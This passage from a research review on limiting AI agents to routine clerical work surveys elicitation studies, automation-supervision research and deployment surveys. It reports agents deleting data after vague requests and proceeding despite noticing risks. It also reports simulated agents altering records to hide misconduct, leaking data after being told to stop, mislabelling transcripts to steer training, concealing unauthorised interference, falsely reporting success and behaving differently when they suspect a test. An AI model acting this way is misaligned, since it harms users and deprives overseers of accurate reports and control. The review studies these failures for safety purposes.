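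Many of the successful wordings left a limit unstated. For example, vague requests to clean something up led agents to delete too much. Jones, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents don't reliably fall back on basic precautions such as preserving data and changing no more than necessary. These precautions are implied terms, like not knocking over the vase, and a small change of wording can make an agent miss them.

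### Why the search gives no base rate

The 72.5% figure for Haiku is the share of variations for which AutoElicit found a harmful wording within ten attempts. The program kept rewording the request until it succeeded or ran out of attempts, and between 69% and 86% of successes for Haiku needed at least one rewording after the starting variation. The result shows that harmful wordings exist close to ordinary ones, but it doesn't measure how often real users type them, so 72.5% should not be read as the share of ordinary requests to Haiku that end in harm.

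The number of harmful results to expect depends heavily on that frequency. Suppose a company's agents receive 10,000 requests a day, and a harmful wording causes harm in 57.6% of runs, as in the repeat test. The company should expect a harmful result about every other day if one request in 10,000 has such a wording, but only about two a year if one in a million does. AutoElicit's results are compatible with both frequencies.

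The study's closest equivalent to a base rate comes from a check on the original tasks. Jones, Zhang and colleagues ran each task five times with its wording unchanged, and their figures for Haiku and Operator include only tasks with no harm in any run. The check removed eight of the 66 tasks for Haiku and ten for Operator. So Haiku did something the judge considered harmful on roughly one task in eight, even without AutoElicit. However, a model had already been used to identify a plausible harm for each task, and some of the judge's findings of harm were probably wrong. The check could also miss problems, since a task that causes harm in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of passing all five runs.

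Restricting an agent's tasks gives some protection against this kind of failure. AutoElicit varies the user's request, but the invoice company writes its agent's instructions once and can test that exact wording thousands of times. This isn't possible for an assistant that takes new requests from staff. The suppliers' emails still vary, though, and a vague email could mislead the invoice agent just as a vague request can. Jones, Zhang and colleagues leave variation in the agent's surroundings to future work.

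Companies could run such a search on their own agents. Generating all 361 variations cost about $225, and a complete search of Haiku cost about $2,300, most of it for running the agent.

### Carrying on regardless

An invoice agent is supposed to stop when it meets an exception. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested whether agents stop, using 90 desktop tasks that each contained a reason not to carry on. In a third of the tasks, the request seemed harmless, but something in the files made it harmful to carry out. For example, a user asks the agent to share meeting notes with colleagues, and the notes include private remarks. In another third, the request left out something important. One user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts, and one deletes everything. The remaining requests were impossible or contradictory, such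 as an order to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access.

Averaged over nine models, the agents set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. Part of the gap was due to limited ability. The two smallest models set out to do it in more than 80% of tasks but completed it in only about 20%. Using a small model therefore gives an employer some protection, but only until the employer upgrades to a more capable one.

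Some agents recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. One said that the file settings it was about to apply were insecure and recommended safer ones, then applied the insecure ones. Another noted that a request was unsafe and unrealistic but decided to proceed because the user had asked for it. The rule that an agent should hand exceptions to a clerk can therefore fail either because the agent misses the exception or because it notices the exception and continues.

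A written warning helped a good deal. Shayegani and colleagues told the agents to consider safety, privacy and feasibility, and to pause and reflect before each step. With the warning, GPT-4.1 pursued the undesirable goal in 44.4% of tasks, down from 84.4%, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 21.1%, down from 63.3%. Other models improved less. An invoice company should include such a warning in its agent's instructions, but even at Claude Opus 4's rate, the agent would still pursue the undesirable goal in about one such case out of five.

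Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, and they tested models from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages aren't base rates either. The size of a warning's effect is probably more informative than the starting rate, because they used the same tasks with and without the warning.

### The same task, eight times

An agent can also fail at routine work without doing anything dangerous. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, built a simulated online shop for computer parts and asked people with customer-support experience to write 150 tasks for it. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. Weaker models chose the wrong tool or planned badly. Stronger ones mostly failed where they had to infer something that wasn't stated. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support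 tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed a message from a parent whose child had bought something without permission, although the parent asked for a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived. Models have improved considerably since then, so the 40% figure is out of date. This kind of mistake still matters, because a company gives an agent routine work on the assumption that the instructions cover nearly everything.

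A single success rate also doesn't show how reliably an agent repeats the same job. If an agent completes a task 95% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will complete the task eight times in a row in 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of trials. This measure, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, is called pass^*k*. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers ten runs on each of 500 tasks, compares it with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. For the same agent, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is almost 100%. Pass@*k* matters to a programmer who can pick the best of several drafts, but pass^*k* is closer to the situation of an accounts department, which pays each invoice once.

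However, an agent that averages 95% does not necessarily drop to 66% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. If it always succeeds on 95% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its rate for eight successes in a row is also 95%. Real agents fall somewhere in between. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 19.3% of single attempts at a set of 87 difficult tasks. It passed 12 of the tasks (13.8%) all five times and another 12 only sometimes. If its chance of passing had been 19.3% on every task, it would have passed almost none of them five times in a row.

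Consistent and occasional failures call for different precautions. With a single test, a company can find an invoice format that its agent always gets wrong and then send those invoices to a clerk, but a format that the agent gets wrong one time in twenty will probably pass the same test. Some models are also more consistent than others. On 50 of these tasks, results changed between repeats for 18% of tasks with the most consistent model and 46% with the least consistent.

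*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents three attempts at each of a series of analytical tasks, which it sorts into tiers labelled go, divert and stop. On the divert tier, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on only 11.1% of tasks. Agents failed the same tasks repeatedly, so bad luck was not the main cause. GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models tested, was consistent on the stop tier, where it got each task right either all three times or never. Diverting is roughly what an invoice agent has to do with an exception, and these results suggest that it may be harder than finishing the job or stopping.

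Chance is only one reason why results vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also considers ambiguous instructions and plans that change from one run to the next. In routine work, an employer can reduce both by making the instructions more precise and using a *fixed workflow*, in which the developer sets the sequence of steps and the agent fills in the details. A fixed workflow also helps with auditing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes agents that reach the same result each time from agents that also take the same steps, and points out that auditing is harder when the steps vary.

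According to the review of earlier work in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), researchers need about nine runs of a 500-task test to detect an improvement of two percentage points, and about 36 runs to detect a one-point improvement. A company that tests a new version of its agent once and sees slightly better results therefore has very little evidence that the new version is better.

### An agent with a short list of actions

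The experiments so far mostly gave agents access to a whole desktop. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested much tighter limits in an application that businesses use to manage their clients. The model has no direct access to the database and can only propose actions from a list, such as creating a client or updating a phone number. Each action has a form specifying the information it needs. Before the model sees the list, software removes every action the current user isn't allowed to perform. The software also checks each completed form for missing or invalid entries. If a request could refer to several clients, the system must ask which one the user means. For sensitive jobs with several steps, a person must confirm the plan.

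Sohail and Haider ran 25 trials with these safeguards and 25 with the permission filter, the form checks and the confirmation step switched off. With the safeguards, the agent completed 23 tasks, made no unsafe changes, and stopped without altering anything in the other two trials. With those three switched off, the same model completed 17 tasks and twice changed the wrong record.

The agent with more freedom got less done, apparently because the form checks helped the model as well as limiting it. When a field was missing, the model received a message naming it, so it could ask the user for the information. Without the checks, it received a generic error, tried again, or told the user that it had succeeded when it had not. In daily work, a false report of success may be worse than a reported failure, because nobody knows there is anything to fix.

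The two wrong changes are an example of an exception inside a routine task. One of the test situations is a request to update John's phone number when the business has three clients called John. The user has the right to change any of their records, and the new number is valid, so neither a permission check nor a format check would detect the mistake. The application's security did stop three other actions the user had no authority to take. An invoice agent faces the same difficulty with two suppliers whose names are nearly identical. Requiring it to ask which supplier is meant solves the problem as long as the software finds both. A forged invoice that matches exactly one real supplier would still get through.

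The experiment is very small. If the safeguards had no effect on how many tasks the agent completed, a gap as wide as 23 versus 17 would appear about 7% of the time. The difference between two unsafe changes and none is even weaker evidence, and by the rule of three, 25 trials without an unsafe change exclude only rates above about 12%. Sohail and Haider tested their own system, in a single application, with one small and inexpensive model (GPT-4o-mini). They chose mostly difficult situations, which makes sense for a test of safeguards but provides little evidence about an average day. They also switched the three safeguards off together, so the result can't show which of them mattered. Their claim that the agent worked 13 to 18 times faster than a person is based on industry figures for manual work, since they didn't time anyone.

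The design is more persuasive than the numbers, because a model can't perform an action that software has removed from its list, however badly it reasons. Sohail and Haider distinguish such guarantees from safeguards that work only some of the time, such as detecting ambiguous names. Limits that exist only in an agent's instructions offer no such guarantee. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models security tasks that they could finish only by breaking a stated limit, and the models kept to the limit in between 34.4% and 86.7% of trials. They would probably do better in ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to finish the task.

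### Misconduct in clerical work

A routine job can also go wrong because the person assigning it is dishonest. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. In one, an agent works on the laptop of a fictional founder who is closing his company. He asks it to send investors a notice about their final payment, answer an investor who thinks the figure looks low, and tidy a spreadsheet. The files show that he has paid himself $35,000 and that the company's lawyer has told him not to send the notice until she approves the figure.

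These jobs are all clerical, so a restriction to office work would allow them. Lynch and colleagues counted how often each model altered company records in a way that could hide evidence against the founder.

| Model | Runs with altered records, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 | 17 each |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 13 each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 |
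| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 each |

In some other runs the agent made the opposite mistake. GPT-5.5 once worked out what the founder was doing, passed information from his files to the lawyer, and later warned investors after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues regard this as a failure too, because an agent that is wrong about its user's guilt could do serious damage. They would have preferred the agent to refuse further help. Both mistakes require only the ability to read files, edit them and send messages, which almost any office agent has.

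In another of their experiments, the model had an even narrower task. It had to read a transcript, decide whether the AI system in it had followed its operator's instructions, and return one of two labels. In all 18 transcripts the AI system had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The instructions added that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When the instructions said that developers would instead use transcripts with the other label for this training, its error rate fell to 16.7%, and that of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the correct label would have bad consequences.

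Models from four other developers had error rates of 1.1% to 14.4% under the first set of instructions. Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the comparison between developers isn't fair. Invoices rarely raise such moral questions, so the experiment gives little reason to expect an agent to misfile them on principle. But it does show that a model can make systematic errors in a repetitive task with no dangerous permissions if it considers the outcome important.

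A stricter definition of "non-compliant" removed most of the errors. With it, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in only 6.7% of calls, although it often declined to give one, and Opus 4.8 gave the right label in 92.2%. This supports the idea behind restricting agents to well-specified work, since the stricter definition left the models less room to substitute their own view of the task.

Whether a model reports its actions matters as much as whether it follows orders. In a third simulation, set in an AI laboratory, agents had to help with an experiment that the scenario gave them an ethical reason to oppose. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once. The other ten models never concealed interference in 200 runs, although many of them interfered openly. A supervisor can reverse open interference the next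 day, but concealed interference may stay in place for months, and a routine check of the agent's reports would not reveal it.

Lynch and colleagues warn that they were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some. A low score may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would have made that model fail. With only twenty runs, even a model that never altered a record could have a true rate of altering records of up to 16% in that scenario, by the confidence intervals they use.

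### Newer models and the step to daily use

Developers have made progress on keeping agents within their limits. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether they exceed their permissions. With the usual safeguards switched off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement in the kind of situation where a restricted agent is most likely to stray. However, by the rule of three, even a hundred cases without a violation would only rule out violation rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

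If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will understate its failures at work. According to the publication Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and did so much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The independent evaluator Apollo Research therefore concluded that its own low counts of misbehaviour were weak evidence about Astra's alignment. Lynch and colleagues found no clear sign that Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved better when it suspected a test. It concealed its interference about as often whether or not it mentioned a possible test, but they had only 20 runs to compare.

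Sify, a technology site, reports that OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious warning signs with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the comparison is closer to daily use than any of the searches for failures are. But it doesn't show how often the warning signs appeared with either model, and programming at OpenAI differs from routine tasks such as paying suppliers.

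A review on the forum LessWrong, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, objects strongly to drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from counts on mundane tasks. The objection is strong if the question is what a model would do with great power or in an unfamiliar crisis. An employer who restricts an agent to mundane tasks is asking a narrower question, how the agent will behave on those tasks, and these counts are the right evidence for it, provided that the tasks tested resemble the employer's own.

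Based on the laboratory results, the invoice company's own tests should include suppliers with similar names, instructions that leave a limit unstated, and requests that contradict a note in the file. Its trial runs on past invoices would show how often such cases arise. The company has to repeat the tests and trial runs whenever it changes the model. Some weaknesses will carry over, as the wordings found with Haiku and Opus did, but the new model may also have weaknesses that the old one lacked. Clean runs with the old model are therefore weak evidence about the new one.

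## Studies of people who supervise automation

However carefully a company tests its invoice agent, a task restriction still relies on the clerk. She has to resolve the exceptions the agent passes to her, and she is supposed to notice the mistakes it doesn't flag. People were doing both tasks in control rooms and cockpits decades before language models existed, and psychologists have studied how well they do them.

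### Bainbridge's argument

The usual starting point is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process control with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that designers automate partly because they think operators are unreliable, but then leave operators every task that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of the hardest work, often with little support.

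The operator also loses the practice this work requires. Physical skill fades without use, so a former expert who takes over a plant may overcorrect and set it oscillating. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet an operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. The operator may also know little about the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

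Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" to supervise a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people do, since the operator has no good basis for overruling it.

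Suppose a clerk approves 300 of the agent's payments a day, and one payment in 50,000 is harmful. She will see a harmful one about every 167 working days, or eight months. Bainbridge acknowledges that frequent alarms give an operator plenty of experience, so a clerk who spends the day on flagged exceptions is better off. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies mainly to rare exceptions, and to staff who have never processed invoices by hand. In 1983, some people were already concerned that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

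### Taking over after a breakdown

Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and her knowledge of industry, without a new experiment. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested part of her argument. Each experiment compared lower and higher degrees of automation, and the meta-analysis measured how closely ranking these conditions by automation matched ranking them by results, from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). More automation tended to go with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51), but with worse performance after it broke down and people had to do the task manually (−0.34). It also tended to go with less awareness of what the system was doing (−0.29) and, less consistently, with a lower workload (−0.24).

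The loss was largest where the automation chose actions as well as analysing information, as an invoice agent does when it schedules a payment. In experiments with this kind of automation, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But that figure apparently comes from only two experiments, and most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, accept that the studies were selected reasonably, but they doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces.

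*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They could still read the instruments and steer reasonably well, although only two of them ever practised with all the aids off.

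The pilots did much worse at the thinking that the flight computer normally does for them. None had recently practised navigating without it, and only one completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every speed indicator gave false readings, as happened before the crash of Air France 447, all but one pilot followed them until the stall warning sounded. Most pilots noticed a problem, but many failed to investigate it in time.

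Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), so following along mentally may preserve the skill. But the pilots had taken no comparable test before they got used to automation, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. A real copilot would also point out problems, but the one in the experiment had instructions not to. The finding that steering skills survive is also disputed. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and concludes that automation erodes those skills too. This dispute hardly matters for the invoice clerk, because her work consists almost entirely of the kind of thinking that Casner's pilots struggled with.

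### Attention behind the wheel

Cars with partial automation steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent such cars to volunteers and recorded what they did. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) describes ten people who drove a Volvo for a month. According to the corrected figures, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

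A later experiment with 29 Volvo drivers had less uniform results. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) reports that the drivers ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more often with the system on than without it. They fell into three groups by software version. In two groups, distraction increased in the second half of the month. In the third, it didn't increase, but these drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

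These studies have small samples and measure distraction rather than missed hazards. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the wider literature as mixed on both workload and glances away from the road. Still, many of the IIHS drivers let their attention slip even though they knew that cameras were recording them and that inattention could kill them. A clerk who approves payments has less reason to stay alert than those drivers did.

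### Endoscopists on days without AI

A restricted agent often works beside people who still do some of the same work themselves. This was the case at four Polish clinics from the end of 2021, when they introduced a tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The tool was on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

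AI may not have caused this fall. The clinics performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that the extra work could have lowered detection (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Detection with the tool switched on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in workload or patients could have lowered detection both with and without the tool.

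Lack of practice is a particularly weak explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half of the later examinations without AI. If the tool did cause the decline, a more likely reason is that the doctors had become used to its help and begun to search less carefully. Rotating people through manual work might not prevent this.

By contrast, a Norwegian trial found little evidence of deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For experienced endoscopists, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced endoscopists, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but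 the rise nearly disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between endoscopists.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once people stop using AI. That would be reassuring about lasting loss of skill, but an invoice clerk works beside the agent every day, which is closer to the Polish arrangement. The trial also doesn't rule out a sizeable loss, because its confidence interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling by medical AI only in the Polish study, so the case for deskilling in medicine is still weak.

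### Checking the work of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents test more directly whether people find the agents' mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 employees of a large technology firm an agent that uses a web browser. The employees could edit its plan, take over the browser, and read a log of every step. They ran three tasks at once, as many office workers would.

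| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online basket | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare the cost of aquarium passes and daily tickets | 12 | 10 |

In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants and the agent they supervised got about half of the attempts wrong. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the browser showed only two. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so this isn't an everyday failure rate. But the errors went uncorrected even though participants had all the usual means of oversight.

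People are much better at catching mistakes that are visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, and in others it had either a defect that made a check fail or a silent defect that passed all the checks. Participants readily spotted the defects that made a check fail, but they often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect and misread it.

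Dissanayake and colleagues separately interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they check less when they are rushed, when little seems to be at stake, and when the AI has done well so far. One participant became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) report similar shortcuts among 17 experienced professional developers they interviewed. The developers had trouble reviewing agents' code, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

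An invoice passes a similar test when it matches its purchase order. If the order is also forged, or the bank details are false, the match would still persuade a busy clerk to approve the payment.

People can still catch errors that software misses. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead agent and several subordinate agents at an X-ray facility. In three experiments, the person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. The agents often caught errors first, so these figures don't show that the person would have missed all the others. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no scientific sense, often by looking at graphs. A clerk may likewise be most useful for questions that the agent's checks don't cover, such as why a cleaning company is billing for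 a month when the office was closed.

### What helps the supervisor

Training is the simplest remedy, but the results are discouraging when it covers only familiar failures. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots reported that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses. These seven did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that the courses repeat a few well-known cases. Bainbridge had recommended teaching general strategies instead, because trainers cannot simulate unforeseen faults. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

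Regular manual work takes less time than it might seem if the amount depends on the number of clerks rather than the number of invoices. Suppose the company keeps ten clerks and each processes ten ordinary invoices a day by hand, at three minutes each. This takes half an hour per clerk, or five hours in total, and covers 1% of the company's 10,000 daily invoices. Bainbridge proposed a similar period of hands-on control in every shift. The manual work should help new staff learn what a normal invoice looks like, though the Polish results leave some doubt about whether it keeps experienced staff alert. It is also easy to cut in a busy quarter, because nothing visibly goes wrong when clerks skip it.

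Monitoring attention has a stronger effect on behaviour, though not always the intended one. In the second experiment IIHS reported in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month, and the car warned them if it didn't detect their hands on the wheel. They triggered 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26%, but the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64% because the drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before a warning escalated. Around the warnings, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. Similarly, if an office system required clerks to scroll to the bottom of an invoice before approving it, they would probably learn to scroll without reading.

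Planted errors test whether a clerk catches mistakes, rather than whether she appears to be checking. If the company slips 50 faulty invoices into her queue over three months, it learns how many she catches, and she has more reason to look. By the rule of three, catching all 50 would rule out a miss rate above about 6% for errors of that kind. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The company can reduce this loss of trust by telling the clerk about each test right afterwards.

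Another proposal is to show people only the actions that have consequences. Participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the full log long and repetitive, which supports part of the reasoning. The researchers tested three kinds of summary with 12 people. People detected the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, partly because a reasonable-looking process persuaded them that the answer was right. They detected the most with a summary built around the requirements of the task.

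They then built an interface that listed those requirements along with the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. A better display therefore saves time, which may help a clerk with a long queue, but the company shouldn't allow larger payments because of it. Fewer approval prompts could also help, but a high approval rate in an agent product can't show whether users read the remaining prompts.

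Leaving part of the decision to a person may work better than asking them to approve the automation's choice. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people did a simulated flying task in which a computer found and identified targets. They responded faster to a monitoring task if they controlled the weapon's release than if the computer did everything. This fits the meta-analysis, in which people coped worse with breakdowns once the automation chose the action. In the accounts department, the agent could collect the documents for a change of bank details and leave the decision to the clerk, without recommending an answer. She would take longer over each case, so the company would save less.

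### Cockpits, clinics and the accounts department

The greatest difference between these settings and an office is time. A pilot with false speed readings has seconds or minutes to respond and can't stop the aircraft, but a clerk can hold a payment until the next day. Bainbridge advises shutting a process down automatically if that is simple and cheap, as it usually is for a single payment. A clerk who doesn't know the background to a case can look it up before acting. The studies of sudden takeover are therefore too pessimistic about exceptions the agent has flagged, provided the company gives the clerk time to do this.

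These studies may overstate how well people handle exceptions that the agent hasn't flagged. Casner's pilots almost always realised that an instrument was wrong, because the cockpit had other signs, and a stall warning alerted them to danger. A payment to a forged account looks like any other payment, and the first sign of trouble may be a call from the real supplier six weeks later. Such an error resembles the silent defects in the programming experiment, which is also the closest of these settings to office work. Most clerks also lack the regular tests and the colleague in the next seat that pilots have. To use the extra time, a company has to create its own warning sign, for example by holding every payment to a new bank account until a clerk has rung the supplier on a number already on file.

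## Usage data and surveys of deployed agents

Unlike experiments, surveys and usage records can show how tightly organisations restrict their agents in daily work and whether they relax the limits later. However, most of these sources come from people who build or sell agents.

### Short runs and fixed workflows in 2025

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had an agent in use or in a pilot, and they surveyed practitioners about 86 such systems (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five.

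Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a fixed workflow. In one of these workflows, an agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve a treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where software checked its results before anyone used them.

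These are mostly limits on independence, and the work was often sensitive. Finance and banking was among the most common fields, at 44% of surveyed systems, and 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. Many of these agents would have gone against the cyber agencies' later advice to keep agents away from sensitive work. The teams reduced the risk in other ways. For example, one agent that investigates technical failures can only write a report for the engineers and can't change the live system. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, who can catch errors before a customer sees them.

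Reliability was the main reason for the limits. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners for their top priority in development, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Interviewed teams said errors became more common as tasks grew more complex, so they kept the tasks simple. Because such limits compensate for a weak model, a team has no obvious reason to keep stopping the model at ten steps once it can complete 50 as reliably as it used to complete ten.

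Pan and colleagues think that human intervention may nevertheless last as a deliberate design principle. One of their findings supports this view. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams said that such agents were still about ten times as fast as people. A company using such an agent would gain little speed by removing a clerk's approval, though it would save the clerk's wages. But the research prototypes in the survey ran for many more steps than the deployed agents, which suggests that longer runs were possible and that teams had chosen not to use them. The interviewed teams were also using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old.

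Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and warn against reading their percentages as fixed estimates for all agents. They also studied only systems that had reached a pilot or full use, so any agents that companies had tried and given up on, whether tightly restricted or not, would be missing from the data. The survey therefore shows how working agents were built, but not whether the restrictions made them work.

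### Limits that better models would not remove

Better models may not be enough to lift a restriction if nobody can show they are better at the specific job. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven companies used AI only as an assistant, for example to write or explain code. Four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs, with people or tests checking the output. One ran several agents that delegated work to each other.

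Teams at four of the 12 companies had tried more advanced uses but did not put them into production. One company in a safety-regulated industry had built a chain of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. It kept the chain experimental because its safety rules required documented limits on how a tool behaves, and it couldn't provide them for a system whose output varies. The problem is again rare exceptions, since the company could raise the average success rate and still not know where the remaining failures are.

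The same interviews show why such a limit is hard to maintain. People remained the trusted reviewers of the agents' work, and Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe this review as a bottleneck that gets worse as agents produce more. One company required two people to review code. The study is small, its sample favoured people who already knew about AI, and it covers only software development, where tests catch some errors automatically.

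*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team. To make agents safer, the developers often reduced the qualities that made the agents useful. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Fifteen had limited how freely an agent could adapt, for example by prescribing its actions or the form of its answers. Eight had limited its tools or surroundings, and seven had limited its independence, for example by requiring human approval.

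Twelve of the 35 developers said that safeguards reduced an agent's performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require. Ten said that this work competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. Regulation encouraged safeguards, since 11 developers gave a risk higher priority if it could lead to legal or financial penalties. These numbers count the people who raised each point in conversation, so they don't measure how often a team dropped a safeguard.

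A product can also become more and less restricted at the same time. One of the IBM developers replaced a keyword search with an agent that writes its own database queries, accepting less repeatable results in return for more flexibility. The developer also turned the agent as a whole into a predefined workflow. A survey that recorded only whether this agent had gained or lost freedom would miss one of these changes.

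### What users do as they gain experience

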